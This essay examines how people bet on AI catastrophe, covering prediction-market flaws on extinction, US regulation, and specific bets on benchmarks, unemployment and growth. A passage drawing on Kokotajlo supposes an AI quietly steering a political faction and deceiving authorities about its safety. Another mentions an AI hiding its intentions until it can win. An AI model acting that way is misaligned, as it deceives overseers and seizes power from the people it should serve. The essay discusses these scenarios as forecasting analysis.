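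A policy bet also gives people a reason to influence the result. One commenter described a $100 stake as a $100 incentive for the pessimist to get the moratorium passed and a $100 bounty for anybody who blocks it. At 10% the incentives are larger, because the result makes a difference of $1,000 to each side. But they are equal and opposite, and $1,000 is too little to sway Congress. The objection is more serious for a public market with millions of dollars at stake.

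The pessimist's willingness to overpay also distorts the market's forecast. If enough people like her keep buying, the price can reach 10% even though none of them thinks the chance is above 6%. A commenter asked whether someone could use many such markets to infer how much doom the traders expect. This would require measuring how far prices exceed the rate at which such policies pass, and governments have passed too few AI moratoriums to estimate that rate.

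Markets would also struggle to show whether a moratorium helps, because comparing forecasts of deaths from AI with and without one can mislead. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, gives an example in which one party's policies would add three percentage points more to economic growth than the other's, but the markets show a gap of only 1.4 points. This is because a discovery of oil would both boost growth and help the party with the worse policies win. Similarly, Congress may be most likely to pass a moratorium after AI has done something frightening, which would make moratoriums look dangerous.

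### Settling every few years

In March 2022, a month before he and Barnett offered their bet on AI milestones, Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to bet on distant questions without waiting for the answer (*Tamay's Shortform*, 2022). Two people agree on odds for the event. After five years, each sends a current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both simultaneously. Either person can then end the bet. If neither does, they report again five years later. If one does, the average of the two reports stands in for the answer, and whoever was closer to that average at the start receives a payment in proportion to how far it is from the original odds.

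Suppose a pessimist and an optimist bet on a catastrophe by 2060, starting from a probability of 30%, with each percentage point worth $10. Five years later the pessimist reports 50% and the optimist reports 20%. The average is 35%, five points above the starting probability, so the optimist pays the pessimist $50. They settle without waiting until 2060, and the pessimist gets the money while she can still spend it.

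Both sides have a reason to lie. If the pessimist reported 90% instead of 50%, the average would be 55% and she would receive $250. To discourage this, the contract obliges each side to accept follow-up bets at the odds they report. The optimist could then make her pay $90 for a claim that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, which she thinks is worth only $50.

The follow-up bets have to be fairly large for this to work. Each point of exaggeration raises the average by half a point, which earns her $5, but costs her 1% of the follow-up bet on average. She therefore profits from lying unless the follow-up bet is at least $500, half the original scale. Besiroglu suggested only a "non-trivial fraction" of the existing bet. He also agreed with the commenter MichaelStJules that both people should have to accept either side of a follow-up bet. However, someone who could place an offsetting bet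 elsewhere would escape the penalty.

With a bet on extinction, the optimist escapes the penalty anyway. Suppose he believes 20% but reports 0%. The average falls to 25%, and the pessimist now owes him $50. She can demand a follow-up bet in which he promises her a fortune if everyone dies, but he will never have to pay it. The contract is therefore better suited to catastrophes with many survivors.

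MichaelStJules raised a separate problem, that the payment may reflect a bad bargain at the start. If the two people in the example had privately believed 50% and 20% all along, their midpoint was always 35%. The optimist would owe $50 for having agreed to 30%, although neither had changed their mind. Besiroglu replied that unequal bargains are a problem with betting in general, and that big bets tend to be less lopsided. But as MichaelStJules pointed out, an observer can't tell how lopsided a bet is when both sides are hiding their true beliefs. Sealed reports of their beliefs at the start would help, but each side would have a reason to lie in those too.

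Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that the reports would be any closer to the truth. People who bet against each other often think the other side is weighing the evidence badly, and five more years won't change this if nothing has tested the claim. Dagon would rather find near-term events for which the two sides' theories imply different outcomes. MichaelStJules suggested betting on how the odds on a public market or forecasting site will change, provided enough people take part to make manipulation difficult.

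### Prediction markets on extinction

On a prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. People usually take a "yes" price of 10 cents to mean the event has a 10% chance. But a "yes" share on the end of humanity can never pay its owner, as *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* points out, so it is worth nothing to anyone who intends to keep it.

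A "no" share does pay, but it ties up money until the deadline. Suppose the market closes in four years and savings earn 4% a year. Even if survival were certain, a "no" share would be worth only about 85 cents today (1/1.04^4 dollars). If it sold for 90 cents, a trader would earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

So nobody trading for profit should pay more than 85 cents for "no" or anything for "yes". The market could show any chance of extinction between 0% and 15% without giving anyone a reason to correct it by holding shares to the end. Traders' beliefs about extinction don't narrow this range. Someone who thinks that extinction has a 50% chance should still value "no" at 85 cents, because extinction would also make any money he saved instead worthless to him. The same is true of an optimist who prepays a bet from his savings. For a market that runs to 2100, the range is 0% to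 more than 94%, since at 4% a year a dollar due then is worth less than 6 cents today.

Lending traders money against their shares, as a comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests for long-term markets, would free the cash tied up in "no". But in a market on extinction, this would replace one distortion with another. If holding "no" cost nothing, traders should buy it until its price reached a dollar, and the market would show a 0% chance of extinction whatever they believed.

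A "yes" holder can still profit by selling before the end. If she buys at 5 cents and alarm about AI spreads, she may be able to sell at 20. But the new owner can't collect from the market either and has to find another buyer.

An essay in the newsletter Strange Loop Canon imagines asking a bank to design something better for a client with a few million dollars. One possibility is a swap in which the client pays regular premiums and collects if a defined AI disaster occurs. The writer began by doubting pessimists who said they couldn't bet on their beliefs. He came to agree that those who expect a sudden catastrophe with no visible warning can't, because they would have no time to sell or collect anything.

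### The markets now open

Manifold hosts many questions about AI catastrophe. Its traders mostly use mana, a play currency that Manifold says they can't cash out. In June 2026, "yes" stood at 14% on James Dillard's question about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, and 814 people had traded on it. Another Manifold question, on extinction from any cause before 2030, resolves to "no" if a single biological human is alive on 1 January 2030. If "yes" were correct, there would normally be no one left to collect, but one trader pointed out that people could still collect if everyone had become a digital copy by then.

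The same trader multiplied several forecasts from Metaculus, a site where people make predictions without staking money. The forecasts covered the steps from early human-level AI to extinction, and multiplying them gave a 3.6% chance of extinction within the decade. Metaculus's direct forecast at the time was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. These figures, now several years old, are inconsistent because extinction can't be more likely within the decade than by 2100. On an ordinary question, someone could profit by betting against whichever forecast was wrong.

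Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, concludes that prices on Manifold's extinction markets resemble opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, calls them "mana-weighted polls". Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That record can only come from questions with known answers, so it is little evidence of accuracy on extinction questions, where nobody can collect winnings for correctly predicting doom.

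Some questions avoid the problem because survivors could settle them. In February 2026, a Manifold market on when a rogue AI would cause at least a million deaths showed a 3% chance by 2030 and 36% by 2050. Winners could collect after a disaster on that scale, but only eight people had traded, so these probabilities are very weak evidence.

Another Manifold question (2024) depends on whether AI researchers' median estimate for "extremely bad outcomes" rises above 5%, its 2023 level, in the next edition of a regular survey. Traders can collect within a few years, but they are betting on researchers' opinions rather than the danger itself. They also depend on the survey's organisers to publish the results, and the market stayed open because nobody had published those for 2024.

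The most ambitious workaround is Manifold's market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, forecasters and perhaps superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. Because the poll depends on humanity surviving, traders who bet on a high answer can collect as well as those who bet on a low one. The price was 38% in September 2025. But experts who have survived may conclude that the danger was never very great. Traders must also wait most of a century for the result, and one has asked what happens if the creator dies before then.

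Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money, have grown quickly by offering bets on other subjects. In early 2026, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten. It suggests that the two sites may lack the right questions, such as whether AI will be misaligned. It argues that such questions are harder to run because many are long-term or difficult to settle, and that the sites have little reason to offer them when sport is so profitable.

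### What American regulators can block

American law allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, to block certain event contracts that it considers contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* lists the categories as unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything similar that the CFTC adds. The law doesn't single out bets on extinction. In 2011 the CFTC banned contracts in the five named categories without defining them. The law firm Cahill notes that nearly every attempt to apply that rule led to a dispute.

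On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule for deciding whether contracts on subjects such as terrorism, assassination and war are contrary to the public interest. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to strike it down, though the president could veto the attempt.

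The effect on AI questions probably depends on how an exchange words them. Under the version the CFTC proposed in June, a contract "involves" a listed activity if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity, as Lofchie explains in *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. A contract on whether AI will start a war would seem to meet this test. One on Congress passing a data-center moratorium would not, and one on extinction from any cause might not either. If a contract falls within the list, the CFTC proposes in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) to consider, among other things, whether its price would provide useful information, which an exchange would have trouble showing for a contract on extinction.

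### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to a refuge. Unlike "yes" shares, these would be most valuable to their holders if the catastrophe happened. Suppose a ticket admits its holder to a well-stocked bunker if disaster strikes in 2029. If a buyer would value the place at $500,000 in a disaster and pays $5,000 for the ticket, she must think there is at least a 1% chance that she will need it.

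The price of a ticket to a refuge depends on both the chance of disaster and how well the refuge would work. Comparing tickets to the same bunker for different years partly separates the two. If a ticket for 2030 costs twice as much as one for 2029, buyers presumably think 2030 is about twice as dangerous. This could work for a pandemic or a nuclear war, which people might survive underground. It is much less useful for AI, because a superintelligence trying to kill everyone could look for the bunkers, so the price of a ticket might even fall as people became more afraid of AI.

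## Choosing the event: broad outcomes or individual benchmarks

Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so many bettors choose an earlier event that both sides should survive. Some choose a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Others choose a broad outcome, a change in the world at large such as mass unemployment or a jump in economic growth. Matthew Barnett bet in 2022 that AI would not pass a list of tests within a few years, and in 2023 that it would transform the world economy within twenty years. He saw a gap between test scores and economic change, so the two bets are consistent.

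### When an event is worth betting on

The two sides need to give the event clearly different probabilities. Suppose one person gives it probability *a* and another gives it a lower probability *b*. The second person sells the first a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price *q* between *a* and *b*. The buyer expects to gain *a* − *q* and the seller expects to gain *q* − *b*. Together they expect to gain *a* − *b*, whatever the price. If *a* and *b* are nearly equal, a slight doubt about getting paid is enough to stop the bet.

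The gap also limits what an observer can learn. An observer who starts out trusting the two people equally should place *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their trust in the buyer if the event happens, and (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*) if it doesn't.

Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will transform the economy. Both have watched AI improve at mathematics, so one gives a 90% chance that it will pass a certain hard exam within three years and the other gives 80%. If they trade a ticket that pays $1 if AI passes, their expected gains, each by their own estimate, total only 10 cents. If AI does pass, an observer who trusted both equally would raise their trust in the first person only from 50% to 53%.

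These exam probabilities are invented. For a real disagreement about growth, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* has two people debate what would happen if AI automated the vast majority of tasks that humans now do. One puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, the other at 10% to 20%. If the second's estimate is taken as 15%, and one sells the other a ticket that pays $1 if explosive growth occurs, the gains they each expect add up to 50 cents. An observer who began with 50% trust in the first debater would raise it to 81% if explosive growth occurred and lower it to 29% if it didn't. Both estimates assume that the automation has already happened, so the two would have to return the stakes if it hadn't happened by an agreed date.

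The exam would suit a different pair, one of whom expected AI progress to stall. The choice between a benchmark and a broad outcome therefore depends on what the two people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to predict the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. That favours broad outcomes, at least for bettors who disagree about the economy.

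### The seven milestones of 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if two or more of seven milestones were met by the deadline. Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked by how poorly he had reasoned about almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects | Too easy: random guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
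| A company uses more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices, to train one model | Too easy: the computing used in training had been doubling every six months |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Too easy: about 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition |
| AI scores above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Flawed: a program could pass all the checks without being correct |
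| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still probably a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Too easy: most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Some of these mistakes were avoidable. If the computing used in training kept doubling every six months, it would grow 128-fold in three and a half years. Barnett reckoned that this growth would easily have lost him that item. He had also taken other people's word that MATH was hard, partly because the best earlier score was only 6.9%, but that score came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old.

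One commenter defended his threshold of 80% on every MMLU subject as demanding, pointing out that ordinary people score about 35% on the test and experts about 90%.

The bet was also easier to lose than it looked because two of the seven milestones were enough. If each milestone had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 42%. At 23% each, it would be about 50%. But the milestones weren't independent, since a better model tends to improve several scores at once. In the extreme case where all seven happen together or not at all, a 20% chance for each would mean a 20% chance of losing the bet.

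Tomás B. took the 2026 version at even odds, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against Barnett's $500. Barnett expected at the time to lose the second bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

In the summer of 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had solved more than half of the MATH problems. Barnett downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He attributed the result to MATH being surprisingly easy rather than to AI being surprisingly good at mathematics. A reader offered to let him replace MATH with something harder, but he declined because he didn't know of another good test.

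By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, eleven months after making the offer, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost when he conceded, because he doubted that GPT-4, which had just averaged 86% on MMLU, had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He had been considering an early concession partly because he didn't want years of people declaring victory. Both men paid, and one of the winners planned to spend the money on equipment for his AI safety research, reserving the right to return it if the milestones weren't reached.

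### Why the milestones did not settle the argument

Barnett chose benchmarks because he thought they were fairly neutral between different views of takeoff, the speed at which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI could have almost no economic effect until just before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so they wouldn't accept slow economic growth as evidence against their view. But they expect AI to do well on tests before then, so they could accept a bet on benchmarks too.

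This neutrality is also a drawback, because if people on both sides expect AI to pass a test before it becomes dangerous, a pass can't show which of them is right about the danger. One commenter roughly agreed with the post Barnett was answering but still wouldn't take the bet. Someone could accept the post's 30% chance of dangerous AI without giving two easier milestones the 75% chance needed to expect a profit from the 2030 version of the bet.

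Barnett replied that he would be baffled if AI were about to match humans while it still couldn't drive, wash dishes or solve math word problems. The original poster agreed about math, but not about driving or dishes. He could imagine an AI that was extraordinarily good at writing software, and so at improving itself, but understood the physical world little better than the systems of 2022. If he was right, dishwashing robots and self-driving Teslas might arrive only after AI had become dangerous.

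After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the short timeline he had bet against. He disagreed. Between 2021 and 2023, his median date for AI that scored very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, which cut the expected wait from nine years to two. His median date for AI that radically transformed human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which cut that wait only by about half. The two dates were still 22 years apart. The MATH result alone had moved his overall date for human-level AI by just a few years.

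He wrote that regulation or war could delay the larger change even if the software was very impressive. He also saw a good chance that nothing would delay it, and thought the most likely date was around 2034. He had lost money on the bet and learned a lot about tests, but he said his underlying model hadn't changed.

### Unemployment above 8%

Manheim wins his bet with Grilo if US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027. In the comments on Grilo's announcement, he said he expected high unemployment partly because AI was advancing quickly and its effects were starting to show. His other reason was that poor economic policy had stalled the American economy, though the success of AI companies hid this in the stock market. He thought those companies would either keep doing well, which would suggest that they were displacing workers, or disappoint investors and set off a crash, and unemployment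 could rise in either case.

Having two ways to win helps Manheim, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose his one-third chance consists of 25 percentage points for an ordinary recession and 8 for AI. If Grilo also gives 25% to a recession but nothing to AI, the two men differ by only 8 points. Manheim could then win because of a recession to which both men had given the same probability.

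A separate bet, due at the end of 2026, is on a crash in the AI market. A crash would show that investors had paid too much for AI companies, which could happen even if the technology later became dangerous. The bet therefore tests a belief about share prices, and a pessimist about AI safety could reasonably take either side.

Thomas Kwa, one of Grilo's commenters, thought that AI couldn't cause 8% unemployment by 2027. He argued that it would have to replace so many jobs that people couldn't find new ones, even while AI was boosting the economy. He didn't expect robots to be ready in time, so the losses would have to come mainly from work that people can do remotely. He thought 2029 might be different. Grilo offered him $10,000 against $5,000 on the same threshold for that year, but Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view.

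Another commenter wished people would bet only when they expected a large profit. Manheim thought his terms were close to fair and was betting mostly to put his pessimism on record. If both sides accept terms they think are barely profitable, an observer learns only that their estimates lie on opposite sides of the odds.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). If it rose steadily from 4% throughout 2027, it would have to reach about 12% by December to average 8% for the year, so Grilo looks likely to win.

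A win for Grilo would still be weak evidence that AI wasn't taking jobs. The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the rate fell in November while the labour force shrank by 178,000. Suppose AI put 8 million Americans out of work. If they all kept looking for jobs, unemployment would rise to 8.7%. If half of them stopped looking, it would reach only 6.5%, and Manheim would lose the bet.

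A fall in the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one might therefore be a better event. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect this share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with AI causing about half of the decline. The share falls when people stop looking for work, although it also falls as a population ages.

AI is also currently creating jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the year's hiring in factories and construction to a boom in building data centres. In the short run, rapid investment in AI could make Manheim less likely to win.

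### The growth bet of August 2026

The wager of $60,000 against $240,000 on American growth is three separate bets at the same odds. MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms, which the parties agreed to on X within about two days.

For MacAskill's side to win, GDP per person must exceed its previous peak by 15%. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded at least one year before the quarter being judged. In a steadily growing economy, this is the figure for the same quarter of the previous year.

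Measuring from the peak matters after a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and recovers to 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3% in that year, but MacAskill's side doesn't win because output would have to reach 115, which is 15% above the old peak. The clause therefore excludes fast growth caused by recovery from a recession, which has nothing to do with AI. The unemployment bet doesn't exclude unemployment caused by a recession.

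Under a second clause, only humans count toward the population. Suppose output rises by 20% and the government starts counting AI systems as residents, which adds 10% to the official population. Output per resident would rise by only 9%, and MacAskill's side would lose despite the boom. Under the clause, the bettors divide by the number of humans instead and get 20%.

Under the clause, MacAskill's side could win the bet on explosive growth because of a disaster that shrank the economy. If a catastrophe killed a fifth of Americans but reduced output by only 5%, output per surviving human would rise by almost 19%, which would be enough to win.

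The third clause deals with close results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates of US GDP for each quarter. If an estimate shows growth of 14.5% to 15.5% over the peak, the parties wait for the third estimate. Revisions made after the bet has settled don't reopen it.

The half-point margin would easily have covered a recent revision. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised growth from an annual rate of 3.4% in the first estimate to 4.3%. An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's growth continued for a year, so the revision raised the level of output by only about 0.2%. The agency could also revise earlier quarters, though, including the peak.

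Alex Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, thought neither side of this one was bullshitting. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he called the disagreement genuine and important and said he would side with Moll.

The 15% threshold suits these bettors but would be a poor choice for many others. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect American growth of about 4% a year if AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2.5% without that assumption. Two economists could therefore disagree completely about whether such AI is coming and both expect Moll to win. A bet on average growth above 3.5% would divide them much better, though an ordinary economic boom might then decide it.

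### Growth bets that run to 2043

In 2023, Barnett made two bets on world economic growth. Ted Sanders will owe him $4,000 if world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. Otherwise Barnett will owe Sanders $1,000. The second bet, with Bryan Caplan, covers only output and sets Caplan's $2,000 against Barnett's $500. Barnett breaks even on each bet if he has a 20% chance of winning it.

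The 30% threshold comes from research on the economics of AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) measures growth from the previous maximum, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count.

In *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023), Caplan says he expects to win because the technology, however good, will run into resource shortages, distribution problems and, above all, political obstacles. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when builders wait a decade for permits. The bet requires growth of only 30%, but the same argument applies. Barnett answers that companies can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children, so the workforce could expand very quickly unless governments deliberately slowed it down.

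The stakes in both bets are shares of the American stock market, bought at 2023 prices. Caplan's reason was that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. The 2026 bettors adjusted their stakes only for inflation, so the winnings will keep their purchasing power but could be small compared with everyone's new wealth.

### What each kind of event misses

A bet on a benchmark can settle an argument quickly, while the loser still has time to change his mind and act on it. Barnett's bet was effectively over in eleven months, whereas Moll may have to wait until 2034 and Caplan until 2043.

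AI can reach nearly the highest possible score on a benchmark without much visible change in the rest of the world. In March 2026, the best AI models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose tasks humans can solve in full. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% on a different setup that used features designed by OpenAI. Anyone who had bet on a score of 90% would have won or lost depending on which setup the terms named.

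Two months later, American unemployment was 4.0%. Output had grown at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third. The third-quarter figure is high, but RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes an economist who attributes it partly to a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to depend increasingly on investment. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful.

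The contrast between test scores and the economy has two possible explanations. The economic effects may still be coming, since companies need time to adopt new technology, or the tests may measure skills that matter less in ordinary work than people assumed. A bet on a broad outcome can eventually show which explanation is right, but a bet on a benchmark can't, because another record score would fit both.

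Another weakness of benchmarks is that a model may remember the answer to a question that appeared in its training data instead of working it out. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded such results, but it is difficult to check whether a result is affected. Commenters under their post disagreed about a study that claimed to find evidence of the problem in MATH. The study had changed the numbers in the questions, which could also have made them harder.

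Economic statistics can also miss large changes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that automating all human work may not accelerate growth, contrary to standard models, if AI also introduces new kinds of goods. Statisticians calculate real growth by weighting each good's growth by its share of spending. If a new good makes up 0.1% of spending and its output triples in a year while everything else grows by 2%, total growth is only about 2.2%. By the time people spend a lot on the new good, its fastest growth may be over. MacAskill's side could therefore keep losing the bet even if life changed enormously.

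Sanders and Barnett partly covered this risk by adding energy consumption to their bet. Kwa also suggested energy consumption to Grilo, and gave a probability above 25% that the world total would rise by a quarter in a single year before 2035. He cited a median forecast of 30% among AI experts and less than 1% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. If consumption did jump, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should put at least 97% of their trust in the experts. If it didn't, which both groups considered more likely, the experts' share would fall only from 50% to about 41%.

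Grilo proposed staking $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000. Kwa thought the bet would be profitable on average but declined it because he expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely.

### Doom without growth, and growth without doom

A broad economic outcome may also come too late to test what pessimists fear. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that humanity could lose control to AI before growth accelerates. The event that matters, in his view, is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. More capable AI would cause both that event and faster growth, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays.

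He imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. It would be much too expensive to replace ordinary workers, so it would do little for economic growth. But a political faction could afford it, and if it was a brilliant strategist, it might become the real power behind that faction without having to conquer anyone with robots. If it persuaded the authorities that its safety measures worked and its critics were paranoid, delay would help it. Meanwhile, an economic boom might not come for years, until new factories and products were ready.

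Kokotajlo also notes, as a historical comparison, that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and doesn't claim that loss of control must come before growth accelerates, since it could come years after. His argument still shows that a pessimist can expect catastrophe without expecting Moll to lose.

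A bet on explosive growth isn't a bet on doom, either. Caplan subtitled his post about the bet with Barnett "I really hope I lose!", so he apparently thinks such growth would be good. The following invented probabilities show how badly a growth bet can fail to capture a disagreement about danger.

| What happens by the end of 2033 | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no boom first | 30% | 0% |
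| A boom, then extinction | 10% | 0% |
| A boom and no extinction | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 50% | 80% |

Both people give a boom a 20% chance, the break-even probability in the August bet, but one gives extinction a 40% chance and the other gives it 0%. Extinction with no boom first would leave nobody to pay or collect, so the pessimist can ignore it when deciding whether to bet. Her chance of winning a bet that actually settles is then 20/70, or 29%. That gives her some reason to take MacAskill's side, but the 9-point gap between her and the optimist reflects only a small part of their disagreement.

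Money won on growth would also be of limited use to her, because half of the cases in which she wins end in extinction and the other half in widespread wealth.

### Baskets and smaller harms

One compromise is to combine several events, so that no single flawed measure decides the bet. A reader suggested that Barnett try again and require three or four milestones instead of two. If each of the seven milestones has an independent 20% chance of being met, requiring three instead of two cuts the chance of losing from 42% to 15%. This protects against one or two bad tests, but it doesn't help much if nearly all of them are too easy, as Barnett decided his were.

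A bet can also rule out other causes by requiring events to happen together. Grilo and Manheim could have bet on unemployment above 8% in a year when output per person reached a new peak. An ordinary recession raises unemployment but lowers output, so it would rarely meet both conditions, whereas AI that replaced workers on a large scale might. Manheim would have needed better odds, because his recession scenario would no longer win him the bet, but the result would have been much stronger evidence about AI.

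Two people can also make separate bets on a benchmark, on employment and on growth, each with its own deadline. If AI passes the benchmark on time but unemployment stays low, they learn that they disagreed more about AI's effects than about its abilities. Barnett's bets roughly follow this pattern. He lost the first in 2023 and will learn the results of the others by 2043.

A basket of economic measures still can't tell us much about extinction. Bettors could instead use a smaller harm, such as an AI system causing 10,000 deaths without anyone intending it. This is closer to what the pessimist fears than any growth rate, and there would be survivors to settle the bet. It would also be a warning, which is one reason Kokotajlo cares whether small failures precede large ones.

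A bet on harm has to specify an amount of harm that the two sides consider unequally likely. An optimist who regards AI as an ordinary technology may well expect it to kill some people, as cars and medicines do, so the two sides might not disagree enough about 100 deaths. They would probably disagree strongly about a million deaths if the pessimist expected disasters to grow gradually. But a pessimist who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can win might think a million deaths hardly more likely than the optimist does, because she expects no disaster short of the final one. A bet with her may work better if it is on an event earlier in the process, such as an AI company using AI to write its own essential algorithms, which a commenter on the 2022 bet suggested.

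Kokotajlo would rather start from a vague definition that captures what people care about, and then work to make it precise, than start from a precise one that doesn't capture it. Barnett and Besiroglu had done nearly the opposite. They specified how fast a robot must put away the dishes and named the blog post that timed humans doing it, but their critics doubted that this task had much to do with AI catastrophe.

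## How large the stake should be

Stakes so far have ranged from the $10 that Unknown posted to Yudkowsky in 2008 to the $200,000 that Andrew Ho has at risk on American growth. Doubling both stakes doesn't change either side's break-even probability, so by expected value alone, a bet worth making for $100 is also worth making for $100,000. In practice, people draft large bets more carefully, and the loser has more reason not to pay.

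### What a larger sum changes

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt, who wants to restrict AI companies, staked $5,000 on a crash against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. Remmelt put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about 25%, and Abramovitch at about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt's expected gain was $2,500 and Abramovitch's was $3,800, a total of $6,300.

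A commenter asked what advantage the larger bet had over staking $50 against $250. At that size, the two men's expected gains would have totalled $63. They had considered defining a crash by venture capital deals and company valuations before settling on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and few people would do that much work for $63. An earlier post by Remmelt (2025), *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, had also asked any taker to prove they had $25,000 in cash, which nobody would bother to request for a small bet.

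Abramovitch argued that small bets allow "cheap signaling", while larger amounts make people at least a little more serious. The best experimental evidence supports him only weakly. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income, in reasoning tasks that tested for common errors such as ignoring base rates. The subjects were among 1,236 college students in Nairobi. With the highest stakes, they took 40% longer to respond but did only very slightly better, or no better. A bettor has weeks to think and can ask other people, so higher stakes may help more outside the laboratory.

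Eleven days after the announcement, Remmelt cut his estimate to about one in eight. He needed a probability of one in six to break even, so at his new estimate he would lose $1,250 on average. He said he would stick to the commitment anyway.

A larger stake reduces some risks of nonpayment and increases others. Ted Sanders, commenting on the 2017 Caplan bet, thought its value depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. That is a reasonable worry about $200. The loser of a $500,000 bet is unlikely to forget it, but she may be unable to pay, or may care more about keeping the money than about her reputation.

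A large stake can also give a bettor a reason to misreport his beliefs. In the comments on his unemployment bet, Thomas Kwa offered to bet Grilo $2 against $98 that Grilo would one day greatly raise his estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war. Kwa wouldn't stake more, "for obvious reasons". He presumably meant that Grilo could win by never admitting a change of mind, which few people would do to save $98 but many might do to save $98,000.

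### Arguments for a large stake

Silas Barta, a reader of Caplan's post, complained that the 2017 bet was too small to mean anything. He mocked the idea of showing sincerity about the most important issues of the day with a sum that was trivial compared with the bettors' incomes over the same years. Someone who earns $50,000 a year will earn $650,000 in thirteen years, and a debt of $200 is 0.03% of that, small enough that a person could agree to it as a joke.

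Barta complained about the stake's size relative to income, and a forum user called Jason made the same point in reply to Abramovitch. Judging seriousness by the raw sum overrates people with high incomes and underrates students and people in poor countries. Remmelt answered that his income wasn't high. His $5,000 may have been a more serious commitment than Abramovitch's $25,000, but readers can't tell unless both men disclose their finances.

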